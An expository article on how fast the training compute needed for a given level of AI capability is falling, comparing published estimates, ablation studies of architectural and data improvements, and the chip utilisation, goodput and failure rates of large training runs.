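Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On the fitted scale, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best available model has risen by about 0.55 a year.

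The second step relates capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

To estimate k, the researchers looked for model families that a lab had trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Only the compute varies within such a family, which avoids the main difficulty of the 2024 study. Only three families had enough data, and all were from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

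That 6-fold annual gain comes from a slope estimated from 12 models, and it depends heavily on which of them one trusts. The estimate is 4-fold a year using LLaMA 2 alone, with an interval of 1 to 10, and 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1 alone, with an interval of 7 to 50. The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it, so the full range is 1- to 50-fold a year.

They also ignored families and drew one line through all the models with known compute. This gives a larger k, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gain from better methods is counted as a gain from compute. This lowers the annual gain to 2.7-fold. A regression on compute and release date together gives 20-fold from much the same data. The family-based method gives 9-fold if the trend follows the models with the highest b at any time instead of the most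 capable ones.

As a check, the team also compared individual models directly. For each narrow band of capability, they found the first model to enter it, then looked for later models in the same band that had used less compute than any before them. Where at least three models qualified, the team fitted a line to the falling compute. Ten overlapping bands gave annual efficiency gains of between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

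The check makes few assumptions but depends heavily on individual models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. xAI probably used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI did. A fivefold discovery by any lab in that month is much less likely.

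### Catch-up progress

This direct comparison measures *catch-up progress*, which is how much the compute needed to match an already achieved level of performance falls over time. *Frontier progress* is the amount by which better methods raise the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute. Measuring it requires estimating how well the old methods would have performed with more compute than anyone used with them.

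*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the direct method to models released between March 2023 and September 2025. MIRI is a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, he plotted the least compute any model had needed so far to reach that score, and measured how fast that minimum fell.

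| Index score to reach | Models that set a new minimum | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7× |

The median gain is 16-fold a year. Scher's headline figure is 60-fold, rounded from 57. He calculated it by averaging the logarithms of the gains, using weights he chose himself that leave out the top three rows of scores. Most of the difference between 16 and 60 comes from the row for a score of 45, where the data cover less than seven months. Without that row, the same weights give about 25-fold.

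Scher then removed one model at a time to see how much each affected the estimate. For a score of 30, the annual gain stayed between about 14-fold and 26-fold. For a score of 10, where the trend rests on only three models, it ranged from 1.15-fold to 10 million-fold. After allowing for other evidence, he expects catch-up progress of about 20-fold a year rather than 60-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

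Scher also compared two Alibaba models as a sanity check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and he notes that it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens. Before post-training, the two models were very close in capability. The newer model did save training compute, but part of the improvement in its answers comes from computing done after training.

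### Why the estimates disagree

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, speeds up catch-up far more than frontier progress. Scher includes distilled models, reasoning that existing models will in practice help train later ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude the distilled models they can identify from their main estimate, though labs often don't disclose distillation. Including those models changed their estimate only slightly, from 6-fold to 5-fold. Distilled models seldom set capability records, so they have little effect on a trend based on record holders. They affect Scher's trend much more because it follows the models trained with the least compute.

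Companies that are catching up also have the advantage of knowing that the new level is possible, and they may learn how the first company reached it.

Labs also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind, which makes later models look more efficient than they are. Scher's index gives heavy weight to recent tests of using software tools, a skill that few labs were training for in 2023, which puts older models at a disadvantage. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this effect in their own data by comparing benchmarks that labs report in their announcements with ones that they don't. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported benchmarks, equal to a couple of months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

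The companies with the best models also mostly keep their training compute secret, which Scher thinks inflates his estimate in at least one case. In his data, the first model to score 45 is Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. OpenAI's o1 reached that level earlier and plausibly used less, but he had no good compute figure for it, so he left it out. Including it would have started the line lower and made it less steep.

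The dataset also lacks weaker models from before GPT-4, because they have either no compute estimate or no score. GPT-4 is therefore the first model in it to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the lines for the lowest scores start from GPT-4's compute, even though a much smaller run would have been enough. Errors in the compute figures add further bias. The method always picks the model with the least compute, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is likely to set the trend. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year because of a few such errors, which Scher found and corrected.

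Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments on Scher's post that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that many people think used more compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted figure fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method overestimated catch-up progress, because some training targets benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. But he agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

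Scher and Shah made fairly similar forecasts. Both predicted the least compute that any model would need to reach 65 on the index by September 2026. Their baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that had scored 65.9 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher's central forecast was a 20th of that compute, and Shah's was about a 13th.

A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows that estimates of efficiency gains depend heavily on which models are included. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The compute used to train the smallest models that reached a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among ten major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small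 developers were included. Over the roughly 26 months of data, these declines equal annual efficiency gains of about 6-fold and 60-fold.

The study's main estimate separates progress that the whole field shares from the advantages of particular companies. The equation it fits is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × ln C + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score and C is training compute. The term δ depends only on the period in which the model came out, ν only on who developed it, and ε covers everything else about the model. Between the first period, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which begins in July 2024, the shared term δ rose by as much as if compute had grown 7.5-fold. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

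That figure leaves out any lasting advantage that a company keeps to itself, and those advantages are large. The most efficient developer in the sample got about 60 times as much out of its compute as the small developers. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. Because models of the same age differ this much, an estimate based on a few record-setting models can vary widely.

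### Which figure to use

Ho reviewed the evidence in the Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026 and called it "pretty shoddy". His best guess is that the efficiency of all training, including post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. He presents this as a personal judgement, not a measurement or Epoch AI's official view. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, includes later items up to September 2026, but none has a new rate for training efficiency.

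| Source | What it measures | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI | Compute to match AlexNet on images, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Compute for a given capability, among record-setting models | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) |
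| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct check | Compute to match a capability already reached | 10× | 2–400× (across bands) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | none given for the annual rate |
| MIRI | Least compute to match a score already reached, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (80%, around a forecast of 20×) |
| Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%, a judgement) |

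For frontier progress, the best-supported figure is about 6-fold a year. It comes from the only approach here that separates compute from better methods by comparing models trained with the same recipe. Alternatives tried in the same study give figures both above and below it, as do other teams' estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also cites about 6-fold for modern models. The true value could still be 3-fold or 15-fold without contradicting much of the evidence.

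Ho's higher guess of 10-fold a year may be closer, since nobody has properly measured the gains from post-training. There are some signs that progress has sped up since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason, although some of that rise comes from more compute. But Ho points out that 10-fold a year would imply a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and are fairly similar in design. He also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute and does far better on MMLU. That comparison suggests a slower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

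The figure of 3-fold a year is reasonable for pre-training up to 2023, and researchers still use it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* used the 8.4-month halving time as an input in October 2026. But the 3-fold figure is a poor guide to how soon somebody with less compute could match today's best models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain dangerous AI, addresses this question because a rule that covers only large training runs stops working once small ones can produce the same model. It cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. For this purpose, Scher's median of 16-fold is a better central estimate than either end, partly because it stayed the same when he removed the two most disputed models. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in two years.

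## Which innovations produced the gain, and at what scale

Researchers estimate the annual efficiency gain by taking the growth in capability, subtracting what extra compute would have produced, and crediting the rest to better methods. This doesn't show which methods were responsible. Epoch AI suggests that earlier estimates mostly overlooked large contributions from better training data and from a few *scale-dependent innovations*, whose compute multiplier changes with the size of the training run and usually grows as runs get larger. If these two account for most of the gain, progress could slow when a lab runs short of good text or stops buying chips.

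### Removing one innovation at a time

Researchers usually measure how much an innovation contributed with an *ablation*. They start from a modern training recipe, replace one component with its predecessor, retrain the model, and see how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Repeating this at several model sizes gives a new scaling curve, which shows whether the gain holds as models grow.

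Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, retuning the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) for every variant. They compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them achieved.

| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the model's internal values before each layer | rescaling them after it | 1.87× |
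| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× or 1.87× (the paper gives both) |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | older schedules | under 1.05× |

The papers that introduced such techniques generally claimed larger gains than Gundlach and colleagues found, either in their own tests or in later papers that tried the same techniques alongside others.

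Multiplying the rows together overstated the combined gain when the team tested it on a "retro" Transformer, with four components put back to roughly their 2017 versions. Multiplying the separate ablations gave a modern model 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. The team attributes the gap to components working best with others of their own generation, so a single old part lowers efficiency more in a modern model than it did in an old one. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs, which are closer to how the team did the ablations, give 2.7.

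When innovations interact like this, each one's share depends on the order in which they are removed or added. In the figures above, moving the rescaling step improves efficiency 1.87-fold if everything else is already modern. If that step is added last, the other changes together must account for 1.33 / 1.87, or 0.71, meaning they would have made the 2017 model less efficient. If it is added first, the others account for whatever is left. Averaging over every order, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value, removes this arbitrariness, but it requires training all 16 combinations of four changes, or all 1,024 combinations of ten, and repeating this at several sizes to see whether the shares shift with scale.

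### Two changes that grow with scale

Small gains of this kind can't explain the 22,000-fold improvement that the time-trend model implied for the decade to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. They multiplied it by other papers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested: 2-fold for sparse (mixture-of-experts) models, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

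Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. To estimate it, they trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters on the same web text and tokens, with matched tuning. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip two generations older than the H100. The Transformer has a steeper scaling exponent, so its advantage grows with scale. They extrapolated both scaling curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a frontier run in 2023.

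The second scale-dependent change is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens to Chinchilla's. The team trained no models for this comparison. They assumed that the original Chinchilla curve was correct and calculated the loss under each rule. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older rule prescribes about 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion tokens, and a well-balanced model reaches the same loss with 3.7 times less compute. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18 times at 10²⁴. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit of the curve, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 2.4 times instead of 3.7.

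| Step | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer divided by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total and a little over 70 percent of the 22,000-fold estimate. Both shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The total is still smaller than the estimate by a factor of 6.5. The paper's first version, in November 2025, gave a total of 6,930-fold, and the abstract of the revised version still gives that figure.

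The share of the gain attributed to each change also depends here on the order in which the changes are counted. The LSTMs in the comparison already had a compute-optimal balance of parameters and data, so the step to a Transformer with Kaplan's balance combines a better design with a worse balance. If both designs were compared at their optimal balance, the Transformer's gain would be about 352 × 3.7, or 1,300-fold, and none of the gain would be attributed to rebalancing.

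### What rests on extrapolation

The 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating curves about 100,000-fold beyond the largest experiments, which used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP. Checking it directly would require training an LSTM with roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-4 used, to match a well-balanced Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the gap between the two exponents. If they hold the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value and make the gap 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If they let the whole curve shift instead, the gain ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but the curves no longer pass through the data. Even the narrower range is so wide that a match within a factor of 6.5 between their estimate and the earlier one only weakly confirms either number.

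The statistical fit is very tight, so the larger worry is whether the comparison was fair to the LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap, as they did for SGD. Researchers long considered SGD hopeless for Transformers, until somebody tried it with very small batches of text. The team did try a two-layer LSTM, but it performed worse than the one-layer version at every size.

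Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers, but also a 2022 study of translation that found little difference between designs, including a mixture of LSTM and Transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* calculates from the original 2017 translation results that the Transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute than the best earlier systems. Those runs used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The scaling curves suggest a saving of about 90-fold at the lower end of that range, which is reasonably close given the different task and baselines.

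The broader claim that much of the past gain needed growing compute holds under all these variations. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, quantifies this using figures from the paper's first version. The gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute follows the actual growth in training runs, but 155-fold if compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 13. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers still accounts for nearly all of the 155-fold gain.

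Forethought also thinks the paper may understate scale dependence. The paper treats mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain rises with scale. The estimates are too far apart to settle the size of the effect, but if either is roughly right, some of the gain in the "same at every scale" row belongs with the scale-dependent changes.

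### Small models with techniques added one by one

The experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* added techniques to a plain model instead of removing them from a modern one. The team trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters using nanoGPT, a compact public program for training models like GPT-2. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, whereas full training takes about 600,000. The multiplier is the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

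The paper sorts techniques into *compute-independent* ones, which should help equally at any scale, and *compute-dependent* ones, which should help mainly in large runs.

| Technique | Expected type | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
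| These three together | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query attention stores less data per token, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both hurt the smaller model more than the larger one, as the paper predicts. But neither improved either model, so the experiments don't establish that they would help at sizes beyond those tested.

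The compute-independent techniques are a bigger problem for the classification, since their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Perhaps they mainly speed up early training, which is all these short runs cover. The multipliers are also noisy. FlashAttention's multiplier in FLOP should be exactly 1, so its 6 percent gain in the smaller model roughly shows how far a multiplier can drift by chance. The published numbers also conflict. In the larger model, both compute-dependent techniques reached a lower loss than the plain model, which should put their multipliers at 1 or more by the paper's definition.

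Interactions were much smaller here than in the retro Transformer. Multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, within about 7 percent of the gains measured for the combinations. Techniques may interact little when researchers add a few of them to a plain model but strongly inside a finished recipe.

These small-scale results support the claim that a lab with few chips can still gain from better methods. They are less useful for estimating how much progress a frontier lab would still make without new chips.

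### Two ways to measure a year's progress

A lab could find that out from its own training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes two procedures, using invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its best model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2026 trains a new one with better methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In the first procedure, the company uses the 2025 scaling curve to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the 2026 model's performance. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3, which Davidson rounds to 3.

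In the second, the company uses the 2026 methods to train a model at last year's scale, 10²⁵ FLOP, and then works out how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match that smaller model. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is a factor of 2.5.

The first figure measures how much compute the new methods saved on the model the company actually built. The second estimates how much the company would have gained from those methods if it had bought no more compute. Davidson wants the second because he is interested in a *software intelligence explosion*, a scenario in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster while the stock of chips barely grows. Gains that depend on larger training runs would mostly not occur in that scenario.

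The gap between the two figures depends on how much compute grew between the measurements. If compute grew by a factor of k, the first figure is k^(γ_new/γ_old − 1) times the second under the power laws used earlier. With the LSTM and Transformer exponents, that is about 1.5 times for a threefold increase in compute and 15 times for a thousandfold increase. With the retro and modern Transformer exponents, the two figures differ by only 5 percent for a threefold increase.

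Davidson thinks scale dependence hardly weakens the case for an intelligence explosion. If companies compare each model with its recent predecessor, compute has little time to grow in between, so scale dependence inflates the measured efficiency gain only slightly. The argument is sound if companies do measure this way, but he is guessing that they do. He has heard rumours of "10x/year efficiency gains", supposes that they come from such comparisons, and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

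Even the second procedure's figure of 2.5 could be too low as an estimate of the gain with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers chose the 2026 methods because they worked at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Had they expected to stay at 10²⁵, they might have chosen others that did better there.

### How much of the gain is data

None of the ablations above compared datasets, so they give no basis for attributing the missing factor of 6.5 in Gundlach and colleagues' account to data. Better training text may improve a model's answers far more than it improves the model's loss on a standard collection of text.

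Patel and Han make the most direct comparison in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They switched from the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model, and from the OpenWebText dataset to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended. UltraFineWeb is far larger, and its makers trained a classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

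They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. The compute multipliers (12-fold for data, 3.7-fold for recipes and about 15-fold for the two together) look less independent. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, adding the data first gives a 12-fold gain from data and a further 1.25-fold gain from the recipe. Adding the recipe first gives a 3.7-fold gain from the recipe and a further gain of about 4-fold from data. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92 percent of the improvement in the first order and 52 percent in the second, so it contributes more than the recipe either way, but possibly only slightly more.

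Careful data selection may also matter less in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little room to store what it learns and suffers more from bad text. A large model may learn more from a huge, mixed dataset than from repeated passes through a small, carefully chosen one. Forethought cites a study that found it is best not to filter data at all when there is enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues point to tests at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other, though the makers of one newer dataset claimed a 10-fold gain.

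Small experiments underestimate the gains from recipes. Many changes to model design keep very large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small model would have trained without trouble anyway, so such a change shows a multiplier near 1. At full scale, the run might fail without the change, leaving no baseline to compare with.

### Whether data counts as an algorithm

Much of this disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that "algorithm" is a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain. Yet a better data filter is clearly a method, since it turns the same raw web pages into a better training set and can be reused. Paying experts to write new examples is closer to buying another input. Both raise the compute multiplier in the same way, because its denominator includes only the compute used to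 train the model.

*Synthetic data*, text that a model generates for training, shifts some of the compute to an earlier stage, as distillation does. If a lab leaves out that earlier compute, part of the efficiency gain it reports is only this shift. The saving is real, though, if the lab had already trained the earlier model for other reasons.

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on Patel's website, extends the argument to reinforcement learning. It describes the process as a way of manufacturing data, in which a lab spends compute on many attempts at a task, keeps the ones an automatic checker accepts, and trains the model to reproduce them. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. Labs therefore also buy worked examples from experts, and *environments*, which are simulated tasks with a way of scoring the result. The essay describes hundreds of experts contributing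 to a single skill and an industry with billions of dollars in annual revenue.

The essay supports its claim with the fact that open models catch up quickly. Epoch AI put their lag at four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface but can't see its architecture or training settings there, so fast catch-up suggests that the answers matter more than either. This is weak evidence at best, because developers also publish their architectures.

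It seems wrong to count reinforcement learning entirely as data, because somebody had to find training methods that work, and a better method gets more improvement from the same tasks. Beren calls it an algorithmic breakthrough, but one that depended on data first making the models good enough. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale, because small models rarely succeed often enough to learn from their successes, and they stop improving sooner. However, nobody has measured the multiplier at different scales.

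The difficulty predates reasoning models. A 2023 survey of post-training enhancements by Davidson and colleagues groups extra training on better data with tool use, prompting and software that lets a model work in steps. The benchmark gains from these techniques can't be compared directly with the gain from a better activation function, because most of the techniques don't change the loss on ordinary text. Fully attributing the gains to individual innovations would require one measure that captures all of these changes, as well as ablations of the post-training steps.

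Methods in the narrower sense also seem to have become more important. Beren contrasts the period from 2022 to 2024, when labs mostly enlarged models and datasets, with more recent work that introduced methods such as DeepSeek's more compact attention mechanism and Muon, an alternative to the AdamW optimizer. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credited much of the recent rise in AI capability to better algorithms. He has access to evidence that outsiders lack, but the report gives no breakdown, and he may well be including data under "algorithms".

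If data did produce most of the gain, future gains depend on whether labs can keep finding or making more of it. Most of the datasets Patel and Han compared were selected from the same web archive, and better selection can improve a dataset only so much. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post about Beren's essay, predicts that progress will slow when labs run out of data between 2028 and 2031. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel and Han that automated researchers could speed up data work, because much of it is trying a dataset and checking the result. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow such an acceleration but not stop it. Neither claim has been tested on synthetic data at frontier scale, and Patel and Han left synthetic data out of their experiment.

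## How much of a training cluster's peak does useful work

Better methods and data reduce the number of operations a training run needs. A lab can also get more operations out of its chips, because they usually run far below their peak rate. Reflection, a lab that publishes its models for anyone to run, gives an unusually full account in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It trained Beam, a sparse model, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. The run needed only about an eighth of the operations the chips could have performed in that time at their peak rate.

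### Utilisation and goodput

The standard measure of utilisation in training is *model FLOP utilisation* (MFU):

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

*Hardware FLOP utilisation* (HFU) also counts operations that the chips repeat. To save memory, labs often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so a training run with an MFU of 30 percent has an HFU of 40 percent. MFU is the better guide to progress because the repeated operations add nothing to what the model learns.

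*Goodput* is the share of time in which training advances. Reflection counts only time spent on steps that contribute to the final model, which excludes restarts and work lost when a job returns to its last saved copy. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) uses a similar ratio, the *effective training time ratio*.

Together these give the physical compute of a run:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s × MFU × goodput × seconds

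Suppose a lab runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 90 days at 40 percent MFU and 90 percent goodput. The cluster performs about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the lab's engineers raise MFU to 50 percent, the same cluster performs 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. Without that improvement, the lab would need 25,000 more chips to do the same amount of computation in 90 days.

Such gains multiply with those from better methods. If the lab also finds a recipe with a compute multiplier of 2, its effective compute rises 2.5-fold (1.25 × 2). Comparing the old and new recipes by chip-hours already gives 2.5, so multiplying that by 1.25 would count the gain from busier chips twice.

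A better method can also lower utilisation. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that sparse models need half as much compute as dense ones. If a dense model runs at 40 percent MFU and its sparse replacement runs at 21 percent, the rate Beam reached when running steadily, the lab performs half as many operations but uses almost as much chip time. If the gain from sparse models is as large as higher estimates suggest, the lab would still save a lot of chip time.

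Beam's figures can be used to check the formula. At 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days. Training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12.8 percent of that. Reflection reports an average MFU of 18 percent and a goodput of 77 percent, which multiply to 13.9 percent, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

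Both percentages exclude some of the installed chips. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for its main job and kept the other 8 as spares, which ran less important work. At that ratio, the racks containing the main job's 6,144 chips held 6,912 chips in total.

### Where the time goes

A large model has to be spread over many chips, which exchange data at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, puts the overhead at 10 to 15 percent on 64 chips for one common way of splitting a model. Scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower, according to the same handbook. Labs therefore put the chips that exchange the most data in the same rack, where the links are fastest, and transfer data while the chips calculate. During Beam's development, one minor routine took up so much of each chip that it delayed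 the transfers. Replacing it cut the time per step by 10 percent.

Memory is another limit, because the chips have to hold the parameters, several more numbers for adjusting each one, and the intermediate results that the backward run will need. A full saved copy of Beam in training took up 7.7 terabytes. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that every way of reducing memory use has a drawback. Spreading the data over more chips adds communication, moving it to the host computer's memory uses a slower link, and recomputing results adds operations. Nvidia's engineers recompute only selected results and store others in fewer bits.

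Some labs split a model into a *pipeline*, in which each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. Later groups sit idle until the first results reach them, and groups fall idle again as the batch finishes. With P groups and a batch cut into M pieces, the idle share of the time is (P − 1)/(P + M − 1). For four groups, that is 20 percent with 12 pieces and 6 percent with 48. Using more pieces reduces idle time, but very small pieces don't keep a chip fully occupied.

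Sparse models bring further losses. They divide tokens among sub-networks, called experts, that run on different chips. When some experts receive more tokens than others, the chips with less work are idle until the busier ones finish. Labs counter this by penalizing uneven token distribution during training.

The experts are also small, so each one's calculations don't fully use a chip. Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication, the work these chips do best, took about 70 percent of the time in the dense Llama 3 405B and under 50 percent in DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model also from 2024. Without optimisation, sending tokens to the experts and back can take up to 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time. Software can group the small multiplications together and run much of the communication at the same time as other work.

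### Failures and restarts

*Mycroft* (2025) reports that Meta recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives the cluster's size as 16,384 chips. Beam's main run needed 103 recoveries. The median wait until the first new step was 9.7 minutes, and the chips then took another 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of their normal MFU. Reflection counts this slow warm-up against MFU instead of goodput, which lowered Beam's average MFU from 21 percent to 18 percent.

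Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps with better detection of faulty hardware, retuned alerts and a different schedule for saving copies of the model. Goodput rose from 73.2 to 92.3 percent. That stretch lasted only 3.4 days, so luck may have helped. The whole run's goodput of 77 percent includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. Without those days, it would be about 83 percent.

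Sometimes a few bad machines cause much of a cluster's trouble. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses the training of Solar Open, a Korean model, on 63 machines with 504 chips in total. Three machines accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators excluded a machine from a job.

Failures become a bigger problem as clusters grow. At Llama 3's rate per chip, the 100,000-chip cluster in the example would be interrupted about every half hour. To keep goodput at 90 percent, each interruption could waste no more than three minutes, but Beam's typical recovery took three times as long. A lab with a cluster that size would need more reliable machines or a way to replace a failed one without restarting all the others.

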